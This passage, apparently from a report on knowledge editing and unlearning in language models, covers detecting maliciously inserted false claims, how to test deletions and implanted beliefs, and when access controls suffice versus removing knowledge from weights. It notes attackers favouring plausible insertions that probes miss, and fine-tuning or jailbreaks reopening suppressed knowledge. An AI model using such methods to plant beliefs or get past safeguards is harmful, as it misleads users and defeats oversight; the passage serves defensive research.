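Without a clean copy of the model, a defender has to look for signs of tampering, such as the strong signal that ROME writes or the traces that SDF leaves on unrelated text. But ROME's signal varied greatly in strength between models, and measuring SDF's traces required a copy of the model from before the training. Probes missed some plausible claims, and an attacker would probably prefer to insert plausible ones. In all these experiments, the researchers knew which claims they had inserted, whereas a real defender might not know which claims to check.

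When a defender finds a false claim in a model, the best remedy depends on what the model had learned about the subject before. If the claim replaced a fact, the old answer may still be stored in the model. A mask like Holmov and colleagues' might restore it, although training one requires a set of known edits made to the same model with the same method. Retraining on the truth can also work. Old facts can return easily, which is a weakness in deletion but helps the defender here. If the model had learned nothing about the subject, there is no old answer to restore. The defender then has to delete the claim, with the usual risks of incomplete removal and damage to related knowledge.

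### Choosing a test

A method's results on one operation can be misleading about how well it performs another. AlphaEdit was among the best methods at making models refuse, but did badly when Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the claims it had inserted in other tasks. Neither result predicts the other, because refusal tests measure whether an answer has disappeared, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether a claim affected many answers.

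| Aim | Suitable test | Result that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous knowledge from open weights | Train on some of the removed facts, test on the rest, and compare with a model that never learned them | The model refuses or answers wrongly |
| Overwrite a dangerous fact | The same test, plus reworded questions and prompts that hint at the old answer | The model gives the new answer |
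| Implant a belief | Indirect tasks, challenges to the belief, and a repeat of both after further training | The new answer survives further training |
| Undo a malicious insertion | Check that the false claim has gone from related tasks as well as direct questions, and doesn't return with further training | The model answers the direct question correctly |

Getting the desired answer from a model is weak evidence that the original fact is gone, and resistance to relearning that fact doesn't show that the model uses an inserted belief. Suppose a model keeps naming Lyon as the capital of France through a thousand steps of further training, but still sends a diplomat to Paris when asked to arrange a visit to the French government. The inserted answer has lasted, but the model doesn't use it in its reasoning. A belief could also shape such plans now and fade after the next round of training,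 so a developer needs to test both whether the model uses the belief and whether it lasts.

The choice of questions also affects whether a deletion appears to have worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models also all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly when shown only the answer options. A score well above 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, therefore doesn't prove that a deletion has left dangerous knowledge behind. Removing the questions that can be answered in these ways, or hiding the options, gives a fairer test.

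### When blocking access is enough

The main argument for removing knowledge from the weights is that the developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack. If the knowledge isn't there, neither a jailbreak nor harmless fine-tuning can bring it out, even if someone steals the weights. Removal could also limit what a misaligned model can do. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work.

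Users of a hosted model can't change its weights. They can only send prompts, and the company can screen both the prompts and the answers. Blocking access to knowledge also lets the company give vetted users full access, which complete deletion would prevent. But screening doesn't stop every jailbreak, and the company's own training can reopen access to suppressed knowledge, as standard fine-tuning did for the RMU model above. The company can retest a hosted model after each round of training and withdraw it if a safeguard fails, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Blocking access is therefore a reasonable choice for a hosted model if the company keeps testing it, but a poor one for open weights.

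Anthropic's 2026 models are an example of controlled access. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the two have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse for cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted partners can use Mythos. Fable 5 therefore stores any dangerous knowledge that Mythos 5 stores, and the difference is in access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement.

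O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use filtering to keep sensitive knowledge out of a model's weights, and put that knowledge in a database that the model can search only when serving trusted users. The filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt would then be an advantage.

Some public evidence suggests that companies filter the data for released models, but it includes few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Anthropic's June card lists filtering methods only in general terms, such as removing duplicates and classifying text. In their experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used filtering to lower accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed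 a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They don't say whether any released model uses this filter. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies could do this kind of filtering but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.
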